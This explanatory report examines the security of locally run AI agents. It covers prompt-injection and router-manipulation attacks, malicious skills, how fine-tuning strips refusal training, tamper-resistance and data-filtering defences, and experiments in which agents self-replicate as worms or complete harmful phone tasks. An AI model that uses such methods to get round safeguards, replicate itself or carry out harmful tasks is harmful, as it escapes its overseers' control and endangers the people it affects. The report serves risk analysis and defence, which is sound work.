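All these figures are probably best cases, because real attackers adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which new attacks easily beat defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. They recommend designing the system so that outside text can't control what the agent does, instead of relying on the model to resist.

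### Flaws in the agent runtime

The same model can be much easier to hijack in one runtime than in another. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in a simple runtime, where the model types commands, and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which provide structured tools. With the model, task and attack unchanged, only 102 of 456 attacks (22%) worked again. Some of the drop is probably chance, since an attack that works once may fail the next time, but it is large enough to suggest that the runtime matters too.

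Ordinary software bugs in a runtime are also more dangerous than bugs in most programs. OpenClaw, for example, runs with all the rights of the user who starts it, including access to files, the browser, stored passwords and messaging apps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, point out that nothing inside such a runtime stops a fault in one component from affecting the others. Even a well-behaved model can't make up for this. For example, a permission check is useless if the runtime performs it only after carrying out the action.

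OpenClaw's developers published 602 security advisories, which are public notices of flaws, between January 31 and May 15, 2026. That is nearly six a day. Zhang and colleagues could recover the faulty source code for 446 of them:

| Severity | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Critical | 12 |
| High | 134 |
| Medium | 250 |
| Low | 50 |

The most common type of flaw in OpenClaw, with 77 advisories, let someone bypass a permission check. Another 31 advisories covered flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, and 30 covered flaws that let outside text run as a command. OpenClaw's count is high partly because people have examined it closely, so a runtime with few advisories isn't necessarily safer.

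A flaw especially relevant to always-on agents is that the runtime may save outside text to memory without checking it, then later present it to the model as a trusted instruction. An email that an agent read in March could then affect a payment in June, long after the user deleted the email. If the runtime stored where each note came from, it could keep treating outside text as untrusted.

Developers can search for such bugs automatically, but standard tools miss most of them. Zhang and colleagues ran two widely used code scanners on 217 advisories set aside for testing. One scanner flagged a file involved in the flaw in 21.7% of cases, and the other did so in 13.8%. New rules written for agent runtimes raised these rates to 66.8% and 75.1%. The scoring was lenient, because any warning in the right file counted, even if it concerned something else.

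The new rules also produce many false alarms. When the researchers checked 50 warnings about a current version of OpenClaw, only 6 pointed to real flaws.

Users can't do this work themselves, so their main protection is to install updates promptly. A home computer that runs an agent unattended for months may keep publicly known flaws. Some users also leave their agents open to the internet. Zhang and colleagues cite research that found tens of thousands of exposed agents on which outsiders could run their own code.

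The program that loads the model can also be a weak point. CVE-2026-7482, for example, is a memory-leak flaw in Ollama, which runs models locally. If a flaw lets outsiders read such a program's memory, they may find the user's prompts and whatever the agent copied into them, even if the model never sent anything to the cloud. Such flaws are harder to exploit if the program accepts connections only from the same computer, but Ruth's phone would then need a secure connection to her home computer to use the model there.

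### Malicious add-on skills

Many runtimes let users install skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent to do a task such as booking trains. A skill can contain both code and instructions for the model. A malicious author can write code that steals files directly if the runtime doesn't isolate it, or use the instructions to persuade the model to steal them.

Zhang and colleagues cite counts of more than 300 malicious skills on marketplaces such as ClawHub, and hundreds more that steal passwords and keys through the model's prompt. These counts show that attackers already use skills to target agents, but estimating how likely a user is to install a malicious one would also require the total number of skills and downloads.

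A model that resists malicious emails may not resist malicious skills. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares the effect of identical injected text in a tool's results and in its description, which tells the model what the tool does. Models' resistance differed between the two. Tests that use only emails and web pages may therefore reveal little about resistance to malicious skills, whose descriptions usually reach the model before any outside message.

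The best-known defenses are to review skills before publication and to run their code in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access. A sandbox makes skills less useful because it restricts access they may need. A skill that sorts a user's email, for example, has to read that email, and it could misuse this access even if it were perfectly isolated from everything else.

### Requests sent to the wrong model

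A router gives attackers an additional target, since they may be able to change which model handles a request without hijacking either model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding certain text to almost any request made routers send it to the stronger model. The attack worked on both open and commercial routers and didn't make the answers worse, so a user would have little reason to notice.

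For Ruth, the immediate harm would be a larger bill. At the prices used earlier, a router that normally sends a quarter of requests to the large model would cost about 3.5 times as much to run if an attacker made it send every request there. Her private data would also leave the phone more often. In these experiments, the added text was in the request itself. I infer that an outsider could probably do the same by emailing Ruth, if her router reads the email when it chooses a model.

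Manipulation in the other direction is more dangerous. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes attacks that make a router choose a weaker model or one with fewer safeguards. Combined with prompt injection, this would let an attacker first move a task to the model that is easiest to deceive. A router can also make this mistake without an attacker. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7B, and found that they sent most harmful requests to Mistral. Mistral complied with all of them, while GPT-4o refused every plainly worded one. Those requests tested deliberate misuse, but the results show that a router built to save money can send dangerous work to the model least able to handle it.

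Manipulated requests can be hard to detect. Shafran and colleagues found that text added to a request to manipulate a router could read naturally enough to pass a filter for strange wording. *RerouteGuard* proposes a dedicated defence and argues that it must be lightweight, because an expensive check would cancel the savings that justify using a router.

Fixed rules, such as never using the phone model for payments, avoid part of the problem, because an attacker who can influence only the router's score can't change them. At the same prices, each payment would cost 20 times as much to process. The runtime also has to detect that a request involves a payment, which is easy for a tool call named `pay_invoice` and much harder for an ambiguous conversation.

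### Errors passed between tiers

Suppose Ruth's phone summarizes twenty emails about an invoice for the cloud model. Hidden text in one email causes the phone's model to write, "Ruth has approved the new account number." The cloud model is better at resisting injection and might have flagged the original email, but it receives only the summary, which comes from a source it normally relies on and no longer contains the warning signs.

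This chain of events is an inference. The experiments above show that attackers can hijack small models, but don't measure how often a larger model then accepts a false summary. The same failure can happen without an attacker if the small model misreads an email.

The phone could send the original sentences and their sources with the summary, so that the cloud model can check the claim. This gives up some privacy and some of the saving from local extraction, which was 5.7-fold in the Minions experiments. It also exposes the cloud model to the hidden text, so the fix depends on that model being harder to hijack than the phone's.

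The local model can also make mistakes when it carries out the cloud model's plan. The cloud model might return a plan that reads, "Pay the invoice if the account number matches last month's. Otherwise, ask Ruth." If a fraudster has changed the account number and the phone's model overlooks the condition, it pays the fraudster even though the plan was correct. Such mistakes are more likely in plans with more conditions. If a model follows each condition 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it follows all ten conditions in a plan only about 60% of the time.

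The Minions and PrismML tests described earlier suggest that small and heavily compressed models struggle with such instructions. Neither test measured whether models skip safety conditions, so how often a phone model would pay the wrong account is unknown.

The cloud model could send one step at a time and wait for each result. This suits small models better, but it is slow and lets the cloud provider follow what Ruth's agent is doing at each step.

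The runtime can check some conditions without using either model. The cloud model would return the condition in a fixed format, and ordinary code would compare the two account numbers before allowing the payment. This check is fast, works offline and doesn't depend on the small model's attention. It works only for conditions a program can test, so an instruction to pay "if Daniel seems happy with the work" would still depend on a model's judgement or on asking Ruth.

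## Which safeguards inside a model survive public release

Developers also build safeguards into a model's weights. For example, Meta trained Muse Glimmer to refuse harmful requests, resist prompt injection and ask before doing something irreversible. These safeguards help Ruth as long as she runs the model as Meta released it. But the weights are a file on her computer, and anyone with the file can change how the model behaves.

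### Why refusal training is easy to undo

A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. According to Meta's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the company first trained the model on curated examples of refusals and of careful answers to borderline requests. Meta then used reinforcement learning to penalise answers that break its policies and reward helpful answers to legitimate requests.

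Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A model that refuses to help attack a computer network still contains information about how networks work, which it needs to answer legitimate questions. Someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. This further training doesn't have to add new knowledge, so it takes a tiny fraction of the data and computing used in the original training.

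Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how further training affected the model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a short stage of extra training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. On Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form biology questions, the model with its refusal training intact scored 0 because it declined to answer, so the score did not measure its ability in biology. A version that OpenAI had retrained to comply and to be better at biology scored above human experts.

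Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already retrained. Wallace and colleagues point out that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

Users can also weaken refusals by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which further training on harmless data damaged a model's safeguards. If Ruth trained her home model on her old emails so that it wrote more like her, it might also become more willing to help with something dangerous. She would have no reason to notice unless she tested it. She also couldn't tell from a model's name whether a stranger had altered it before sharing it, but she could compare the file's fingerprint with one the developer published.

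### Why nobody can recall a released model

A provider can fix a hosted model for every user at once. After a model's public release, its developer can publish a better version but can't change or delete the copies already on other people's computers.

Meta has already had to correct files that it published for Muse Glimmer. According to the model's Hugging Face page, early versions contained a faulty template, the pattern that arranges a conversation for the model, which could give the model two conflicting settings for how long to reason. Meta asked people who had downloaded the old files to download the corrected ones. Users would want to fix a minor fault like this, but if the flaw had been a way to get harmful answers, the people most interested in exploiting it would have kept the old files.

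Deleting the original wouldn't help either, because other organisations publish their own copies and conversions of popular models, as Unsloth does with Muse Glimmer. Anyone can also keep the 16.8 GB version on a cheap memory stick.

Muse Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, requires people who redistribute the model to keep certain notices and mark the files they have changed, but it doesn't restrict what people use the model for. Its copyright permissions are irrevocable, so Meta can't withdraw them from people who comply with the terms.

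Meta's earlier Llama models came with a use policy that banned purposes such as developing weapons. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomes the change to Apache 2.0, calling that licence "clean" and the Llama licences "janky". Developers who want to build products have good reasons to prefer a short, familiar licence with few conditions. Dropping the old conditions probably reduces safety only slightly, because a scammer willing to commit fraud won't be deterred by a licence.

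Licences have more effect on organisations that operate openly than on people who run a model privately. A company that hosts a model or builds it into a phone has lawyers, customers and assets, so a developer can threaten to sue it. A licence could require such companies to keep a safety filter or refuse certain customers. But a developer can act only on violations it discovers, and it can't see how someone uses a model on a home computer. Meta's model card says that people under 18 should not download or use Muse Glimmer, yet Meta has no way to check who is running a copy.

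### Training a model to resist tampering

Hossain and colleagues group proposed defences against the removal of safeguards by whether they operate before release, while someone retrains the model, or after retraining as a repair. A company that retrains models for customers on its own servers can use all three. When the weights are public, only defences added before release can work against someone who wants to remove the safeguards, because that person controls everything done to their copy afterwards.

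The best-known of these is TAR, short for tamper-attack resistance, which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer simulates attacks during training. It retrains a temporary copy of the model to remove the safeguards, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. It repeats this with many attacks, while also training the model to stay useful. In simplified form, the training tries to minimise:

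total loss = loss on ordinary tasks + λ × average safety loss after simulated attacks

A loss measures error, and λ sets how much tamper resistance counts compared with usefulness. The average covers only the attacks the developer simulated. Someone with the weights can try other attacks as often as they like without the developer knowing.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) tested TAR and other defences and found that modest changes to an attack could defeat protections that had seemed durable. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found the same problem across the field. Papers that propose defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one small update to the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best last only several hundred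 steps.

*TamperBench* is the broadest test so far. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, about the range that fits on phones and laptops. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including one hardened with TAR. The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, or 360 attempts per model, and kept the most harmful result. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, since a badly damaged model is less useful to an attacker.

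Harm was measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that rises when an answer to a dangerous request is compliant, specific and convincing. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced an average score above 0.74, and none of the five added defences prevented this. Scores this high mean that the models had largely stopped refusing but remained capable. The scale measures how helpful an answer appears, not whether it would work in practice, so 0.74 doesn't mean that 74% of the answers would enable real harm.

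The study is little help in choosing a tamper-resistant model. Hossain and colleagues found signs that post-training affects how easily people can tamper with a model, but the effect went in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. Another 2026 paper is titled *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

Tamper resistance may still be worth having as protection against accidents. A defence that fails against an attacker who tries 360 ways of breaking it might still hold when Ruth trains her model on old emails. But developers shouldn't count on it when deciding whether to release a model, because current evidence suggests that refusals don't make an otherwise dangerous release safe.

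### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the text before pre-training, so the model never learns it. Removing the model's refusals then reveals much less, because the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text had much less knowledge of such threats and performed about as well on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the models on it. The models trained on filtered text withstood thousands of steps of this training, far more than models whose safeguards had been added after pre-training.

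*TamperBench* doesn't contradict this result, because it tested models' refusals and not their knowledge. Undoing data filtering is harder than undoing refusals, because someone has to find the missing material, judge which parts are correct and train the model on it. A person who could do all this would need the model's help less than a novice would.

The filter has to be thorough, since useful facts usually appear in many documents. If a fact appears in k documents and the filter independently catches a share c of them, the chance that it removes every copy is:

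chance of complete removal = cᵏ

If a fact appears in 40 documents, a filter that catches 99% of them has a 67% chance of removing every copy. At 95% the chance falls to 13%, and at 50% it is about one in a trillion. These figures are rough because real filters tend to miss similar documents together and a model may not learn a fact it sees only once or twice.

OpenAI filtered hazardous content out of the training data for gpt-oss and also removed about half of several biology datasets. To find out whether the second step had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full biology datasets. They trained both models to stop refusing, and the two performed about equally well on biology, so halving the data had little effect. Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more encouraging interpretation, that an attacker may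 not gain much by simply training gpt-oss on more biology text. Halving some datasets is a much weaker measure than the targeted removal in *Deep Ignorance*, so this result is poor evidence against filtering in general.

Muse Glimmer's developers don't appear to have used this defence. Their technical report describes filtering the pre-training data for quality and duplicates, and removing text that overlapped with benchmarks, but mentions no filter for dangerous knowledge. Muse Glimmer answered 86.5% of the biology questions correctly in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could contribute to weapons. Gemma 4 31B scored 85.9% and Qwen3.6 27B scored 84.8%. All three models had most of the knowledge that this test covers, whatever filtering their developers did.

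The main limit of data filtering is that an agent can look up what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Similarly, a model trained on nothing about chess could read the rules on a website and explain them correctly, though it would probably play badly. Most agents can search the web. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser in its worst-case tests because the company's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biology risk.

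Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data still has some value when the agent can search the web. Not all dangerous information is online, and a model that lacks background knowledge is worse at judging which sources are right. Practical laboratory skill is hard to get from a web page. Web searches also pass through companies that can remove results or keep records, whereas answers a model gives from its own weights on a home computer do not. Filtering protects best when an agent works entirely offline, but few people would choose such an agent, and nobody can force a user to keep one offline.

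Filtering also works only for knowledge that ordinary users can do without. Few people need detailed information about dangerous pathogens, so a developer can remove much of it without making the model much less useful. But breaking into computers requires many of the same skills as programming and fixing them, and writing a convincing scam message takes the same skill as writing a friendly email. A developer can't filter out those skills and still have a useful personal agent.

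Only the original developer can apply the defence cheaply, because it must be applied before the most expensive stage of training. A company that adapts someone else's open model, as PrismML did with Qwen, starts with whatever knowledge the model already has.

### What quantisation does to safety training

Nearly everyone who runs a model on a phone uses a quantised version, so safety training helps them only if it survives quantisation. It may not always survive, because safety training often changes individual weights only slightly, and quantisation rounds the weights, which can erase small changes.

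Suppose safety training moves one weight from 0.31 to 0.33, and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. If another weight moves from 0.34 to 0.36, they round to 0.3 and 0.4, and the change becomes five times as large. Across billions of weights, these rounding errors partly cancel out, which is why mild quantisation works. With fewer bits, the storable values are further apart, so the errors are larger.

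*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a design for adding outside checks to small models, cites recent studies in which compression introduced or worsened safety weaknesses. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), a comparison of compression methods, found that moderate quantisation largely preserved safety-related behaviour, while extreme quantisation damaged it. Ordinary performance tests didn't reliably reveal the damage.

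That last finding is a problem for how companies currently test compressed models. Meta's accuracy tests of its quantised builds of Muse Glimmer showed only slight losses, but Meta reports no comparison of how often the builds refuse harmful requests or resist prompt injection. A large loss of safety would be surprising at roughly four bits per weight, but less so in the 1-bit version of Bonsai 27B, which lost more than 12 points on instruction following in PrismML's tests. PrismML's published benchmarks don't measure refusals, which might have become rarer, more common or less consistent.

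Developers have several ways to repair or prevent the damage from quantisation. *Q-resafe* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the weights most important for safety after quantisation, and reports that it restores much of the lost safety with little effect on usefulness. Developers can also simulate the rounding during training, so that the model learns to work with it. Meta's report says that Google trained Gemma 4 this way to fit the model into limited memory. If the training includes refusals, it should help preserve those too.

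Another option is to choose more carefully which weights to store in fewer bits. For the larger build of Muse Glimmer, Meta used an automated search that gave each group of weights four, five or six bits, and looked for the combination whose predictions stayed closest to the original model's. A developer could include harmful requests and hidden instructions in the text used for this comparison, so that the search would favour combinations that preserve the original model's responses to them.

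Whoever compresses the model has to do this work, and that is often not the original developer. Hobbyists publish quantised versions within days of a release, usually with no test results beyond accuracy. Ruth can reduce her risk by choosing a build from the original developer and avoiding the most extreme compression. None of these repairs stops someone who wants to remove the refusals, since they can do so before or after quantisation.

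### Testing the worst case before release

Because a release is permanent and people can remove a model's refusals, a developer needs to know before release how dangerous others could make the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts this and says that testing should cover the ways a malicious group could feasibly modify the model.

Wallace and colleagues therefore simulated an attack. They assumed a technically skilled group with good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Besides the version trained only to stop refusing, they trained one to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, using hacking-competition exercises. They did not release any of these versions.

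Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. On a test of practical biology knowledge, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. It did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests and was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

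OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In SecureBio's tests, the retrained model scored on average about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model that was already public, when both had a browser. OpenAI hadn't retrained DeepSeek R1 or any other competing model. Retraining them would probably have raised their scores, so this comparison is more likely to overstate the risk gpt-oss added than to understate it.

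Repeated comparisons with existing models can still miss a gradual rise in risk. If ten successive releases each score 3 points above the best open model at the time, each step looks minor, but the tenth release is 30 points above the original level. OpenAI's absolute threshold guards against this, provided that developers keep applying it alongside the comparison.

The test has other gaps. OpenAI ran it once, in 2025, but people can keep improving the released model with newer training methods and better tools. The benchmarks are mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous work and don't measure what a novice could achieve with the model's help. The test covered only the most severe risks, so it provides no evidence about fraud, harassment or surveillance at home. OpenAI also didn't put the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a consumer graphics card, through the same process as the 120-billion-parameter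 version, though a weaker model from the same family is unlikely to have scored higher.

### What Meta tested in Muse Glimmer

Meta's assessment of Muse Glimmer was less demanding. Meta's safety framework didn't require a full assessment because Muse Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark, the larger model it learned from. Meta assessed it anyway as a precaution and rated it "moderate or lower" for all three severe risks it considers: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

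To assess chemical and biological risk, Meta measured the model's knowledge directly. The table gives the percentages from Unsloth's copy of the model card. Kimi K3 is the very large open model that most people can use only through a hosting company.

| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
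| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Meta concludes that Muse Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because it is roughly in line with other models of its size and weaker than larger open models. The scores support this. Of the three small models, Muse Glimmer scored highest on two of the six tests, lowest on one and in between on three, and it scored below Kimi K3 on all six. Meta also ran tests based on the obstacles that would stop a real attacker and reached the same rating.

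The comparison with Kimi K3 is less reassuring than it looks, because a company hosting Kimi K3 can refuse a request for help with a weapon, but no company receives that request when someone runs Muse Glimmer at home. Muse Glimmer scored within two points of Kimi K3 on laboratory protocols. Gemma and Qwen are a more relevant comparison because people can already run them without supervision. Muse Glimmer seems to add little compared with those models, too.

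Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's ratings for the other two risks, cyber and loss of control, instead of measuring them in the same way. It gave the model the same ratings as Muse Spark 1.0, which it considers broadly stronger. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes evaluations of Muse Spark 1.0 in all three areas. The inference is reasonable for the model as released if Muse Glimmer is weaker at every relevant skill. But Muse Glimmer could be broadly weaker and still be as good or better at some of those skills, particularly since Meta designed it for long tasks with tools.

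The inference is weaker for a modified model. Even if Muse Glimmer is less capable than Muse Spark, a version trained specifically for cyberattacks might not be. In OpenAI's tests, the retrained gpt-oss stayed below o3 on most measures but passed it on one. Only measurement can show how far Muse Glimmer starts below Muse Spark and how much this kind of training would improve it.

The risk of losing control of a model depends on where it runs as well as on what it can do. Meta keeps Muse Spark's weights secure and can stop the model on its own servers, but it can't stop an agent using Muse Glimmer that starts doing something dangerous on a stranger's computer. A weaker model could therefore be harder to contain, and a rating inherited from Muse Spark doesn't take this into account.

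Neither the model card nor Meta's later technical report describes any test of a tampered version. The technical report explains how Meta trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but not how many of those refusals remain after someone tries to remove them. According to the model card, Meta tested common uses with filters on the model's inputs and outputs, so those results apply to a more protected system than the one a person gets by downloading only the weights.

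| | gpt-oss-120b | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested for severe risks | near-final model and retrained versions | unmodified model |
| Biology and chemistry | measured before and after retraining | measured |
| Cyberattacks | measured after retraining | inferred from Muse Spark 1.0 |
| Third risk | self-improvement: left out of the retraining, because OpenAI judged it not close to High | loss of control: inferred from Muse Spark 1.0 |
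| Result | below High | moderate or lower |

Comparing Meta's model with Gemma and Qwen as released may be a fair shortcut for estimating marginal risk. People can remove the refusals from Gemma and Qwen as well, so if the unmodified models have similar abilities, the modified ones probably do too. But the shortcut assumes that all three would improve by about the same amount with retraining and tools. It also assumes that the earlier releases were safe enough to serve as a baseline, which Meta's comparison can't establish.

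Meta could check the first assumption fairly easily. It could train a private copy of Muse Glimmer to stop refusing, give it a browser, and rerun the same six tests along with a set of cybersecurity exercises. With the same training and hardware, a 30-billion-parameter model would cost less to retrain than gpt-oss-120b only if it used fewer active parameters, but a basic version of the test would still need far less than OpenAI's seven-figure budget. Meta published the weights on August 10, 2026 and the technical report on October 26, so anyone else had eleven weeks to run such a test for their own purposes before the report appeared.

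## What people can do with a model that no provider supervises

Someone who wants to cause harm can download the same models and agent runtimes that Ruth uses and run them without a provider's supervision. Most of the evidence on what such a person can do comes from experiments, and only a little comes from real attacks.

### A worm that runs its own model

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Like other traditional worms, it exploited flaws that its creators had chosen in advance, so patching those flaws stopped it.

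Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether a worm could use a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, gave the worm an open-weight model from 2025 without retraining it. In 15 runs of seven days each, they released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices.

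On average, in a network of 33 machines, the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. Guan and colleagues say the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but they seem to have divided the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 weaknesses. Dividing by all 33 machines gives 70%.

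The researchers designed the worm as a tiered system. Copies on machines with a powerful graphics processor can run the model, and copies on weaker machines send their reasoning requests to those copies. If a stronger machine is overloaded or goes offline, the requests go to another. Defenders therefore can't stop the worm by shutting down one server, and no company handles the requests, so none can refuse them.

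Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and faulty code caused two-thirds of the failures. But a worm that runs on stolen hardware can try again at no cost to the attacker. If attempts were independent, three would be enough 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³). In practice, the worm still didn't control about 30% of the machines after a week, so some must have resisted many attempts.

The worm also exploited flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. It received public descriptions of them while running and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This supports the earlier point that omitting knowledge from a model's training data protects less when an agent can look it up.

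### The limits of the test network

The test network was much easier to attack than most real ones. Guan and colleagues put at least one exploitable weakness on every machine, installed no antivirus software or other active defence, and let every machine contact every other. The results show how well the worm can attack a vulnerable machine once it has found one, but not whether it could find a few vulnerable machines among many well-protected ones or avoid detection.

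The worm was also slow and easy to notice. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of model calls, and the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the experiment is stronger evidence that such a program can adapt than that it can stay hidden. Defenders could still stop the worm from spreading by dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and installing patches.

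In the main runs, the worm did all its reasoning on a shared pool of models instead of setting up its own, because the researchers had only 30 graphics processors and wanted to test several networks at once. In a separate test of the setup step, the worm installed a working model and a copy of itself in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that a real worm starting with one suitable machine might spread more slowly.

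The model wasn't small in the sense used here, either. The researchers ran it on processors such as the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. Ruth's phone and home computer couldn't run it at that size, although a worm could still use them to reach other machines.

These limits make the experiment weak evidence about how much damage such a worm would do today, but better evidence that developers can underestimate a model by testing it in too simple a runtime. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss relied mainly on retraining the model, and OpenAI rated the result below High in cybersecurity. Guan and colleagues didn't change their model's weights. They worked on the runtime, which divided the task into small steps and supplied reference material when the model needed it. They didn't test gpt-oss against OpenAI's threshold, so their result doesn't prove OpenAI's rating wrong.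 But people can write a better runtime years after a model's release, and no pre-release test can include it.

The work is a preprint still under peer review. The researchers have withheld many details to avoid helping criminals, which is sensible but means that outsiders can't yet repeat the experiment.

### Smaller models and a ransomware prototype

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could break into a vulnerable server, steal login details and start a working copy of a model and its runtime there. Qwen3.6-27B, the Alibaba model that PrismML compressed for phones, is close to the largest that fits on a gaming card. It succeeded in 33% of attempts, while a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6% to 19%.

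Air and colleagues gave hosted models the same task, which included installing Qwen's weights. GPT-5.4 also succeeded in 33% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%, while the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 0% and 6%. On this test, a 27-billion-parameter model did better than leading hosted models of the previous generation. The smaller model ran on an A100, so the result doesn't show how well a version compressed for a gaming card or a phone would do.

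Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model, regardless of size, lags six to seven months behind in cyber skills. Skills probably take longer to reach home hardware, although this one test suggests the delay can be under a year for some tasks.

In August 2025, the security company ESET reported another program that used an open model, ransomware it called PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them. ESET did not yet know that PromptLock was a university prototype built by Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0*, explains that the program contains only instructions in ordinary language. A model turns these into harmful code while the program is running, so the code can differ each time.

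The prototype shows that open models can write working parts of ransomware and direct an attack without human help, but not that criminals were using them this way.

### Harmful tasks on real phones

The best evidence on small models comes from tests on phones. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful instructions in plain language, such as posting a ticket scam or insulting a particular person. They ran five models on the same 50 tasks, using a real phone with commercial apps. A person had to approve each step and blocked the final harmful one, such as tapping "send". A task counted as complete if the agent reached that final step.

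| Model | Where it ran | Completed | Refused | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | local | 96% | 0% | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | hosted | 86% | 14% | 320 |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B | local | 78% | 0% | 58 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | hosted | 78% | 20% | 272 |
| GPT-5.4 | hosted | 6% | 76% | 204 |

The 8-billion-parameter GUI-Owl was faster than the researchers, who took 78 seconds per task on average when they did the tasks themselves. The local models ran on a consumer graphics card and controlled the phone from there, much as Ruth's home computer could control her phone.

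AutoGLM's score is surprisingly high, given that a 9-billion-parameter AutoGLM model completed only 26.7% of ordinary phone tasks in the tests by Tang and colleagues described earlier. The apps and scoring were different, but many harmful tasks may also be easier because they require little more than posting a comment or sending a message. In a stricter test with 144 tasks, in which every step had to match a recorded example, GUI-Owl completed 48.6% of all tasks and 68.0% of those involving fraud.

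GUI-Owl refused none of these 144 tasks when Sun and colleagues told it to carry them out, even though nobody had removed its safety training. When they asked it whether the tasks were harmful, it answered correctly for 68.8% of them. One possible reason they give for the lack of refusals is that its developers trained it to operate phones after its safety training, which may have weakened its tendency to refuse.

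The refusal rates depend partly on how misuse is defined. Sun and colleagues counted a task as misuse if its outcome would break one of six Chinese laws and regulations. About 12% of the original cases involved content that is legal in many countries, such as showing off wealth to provoke envy or arguing against marriage. Harassment, fraud and buying controlled goods, which most countries restrict, made up 55%.

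Sun and colleagues conclude that small open-weight agents may already be good, fast and cheap enough for large-scale automated misuse. Their tests support this for single tasks, but they didn't test misuse at scale. They counted a task that called for many comments or reports as complete after two. A real campaign would need thousands, and the apps might limit or ban the accounts it used.

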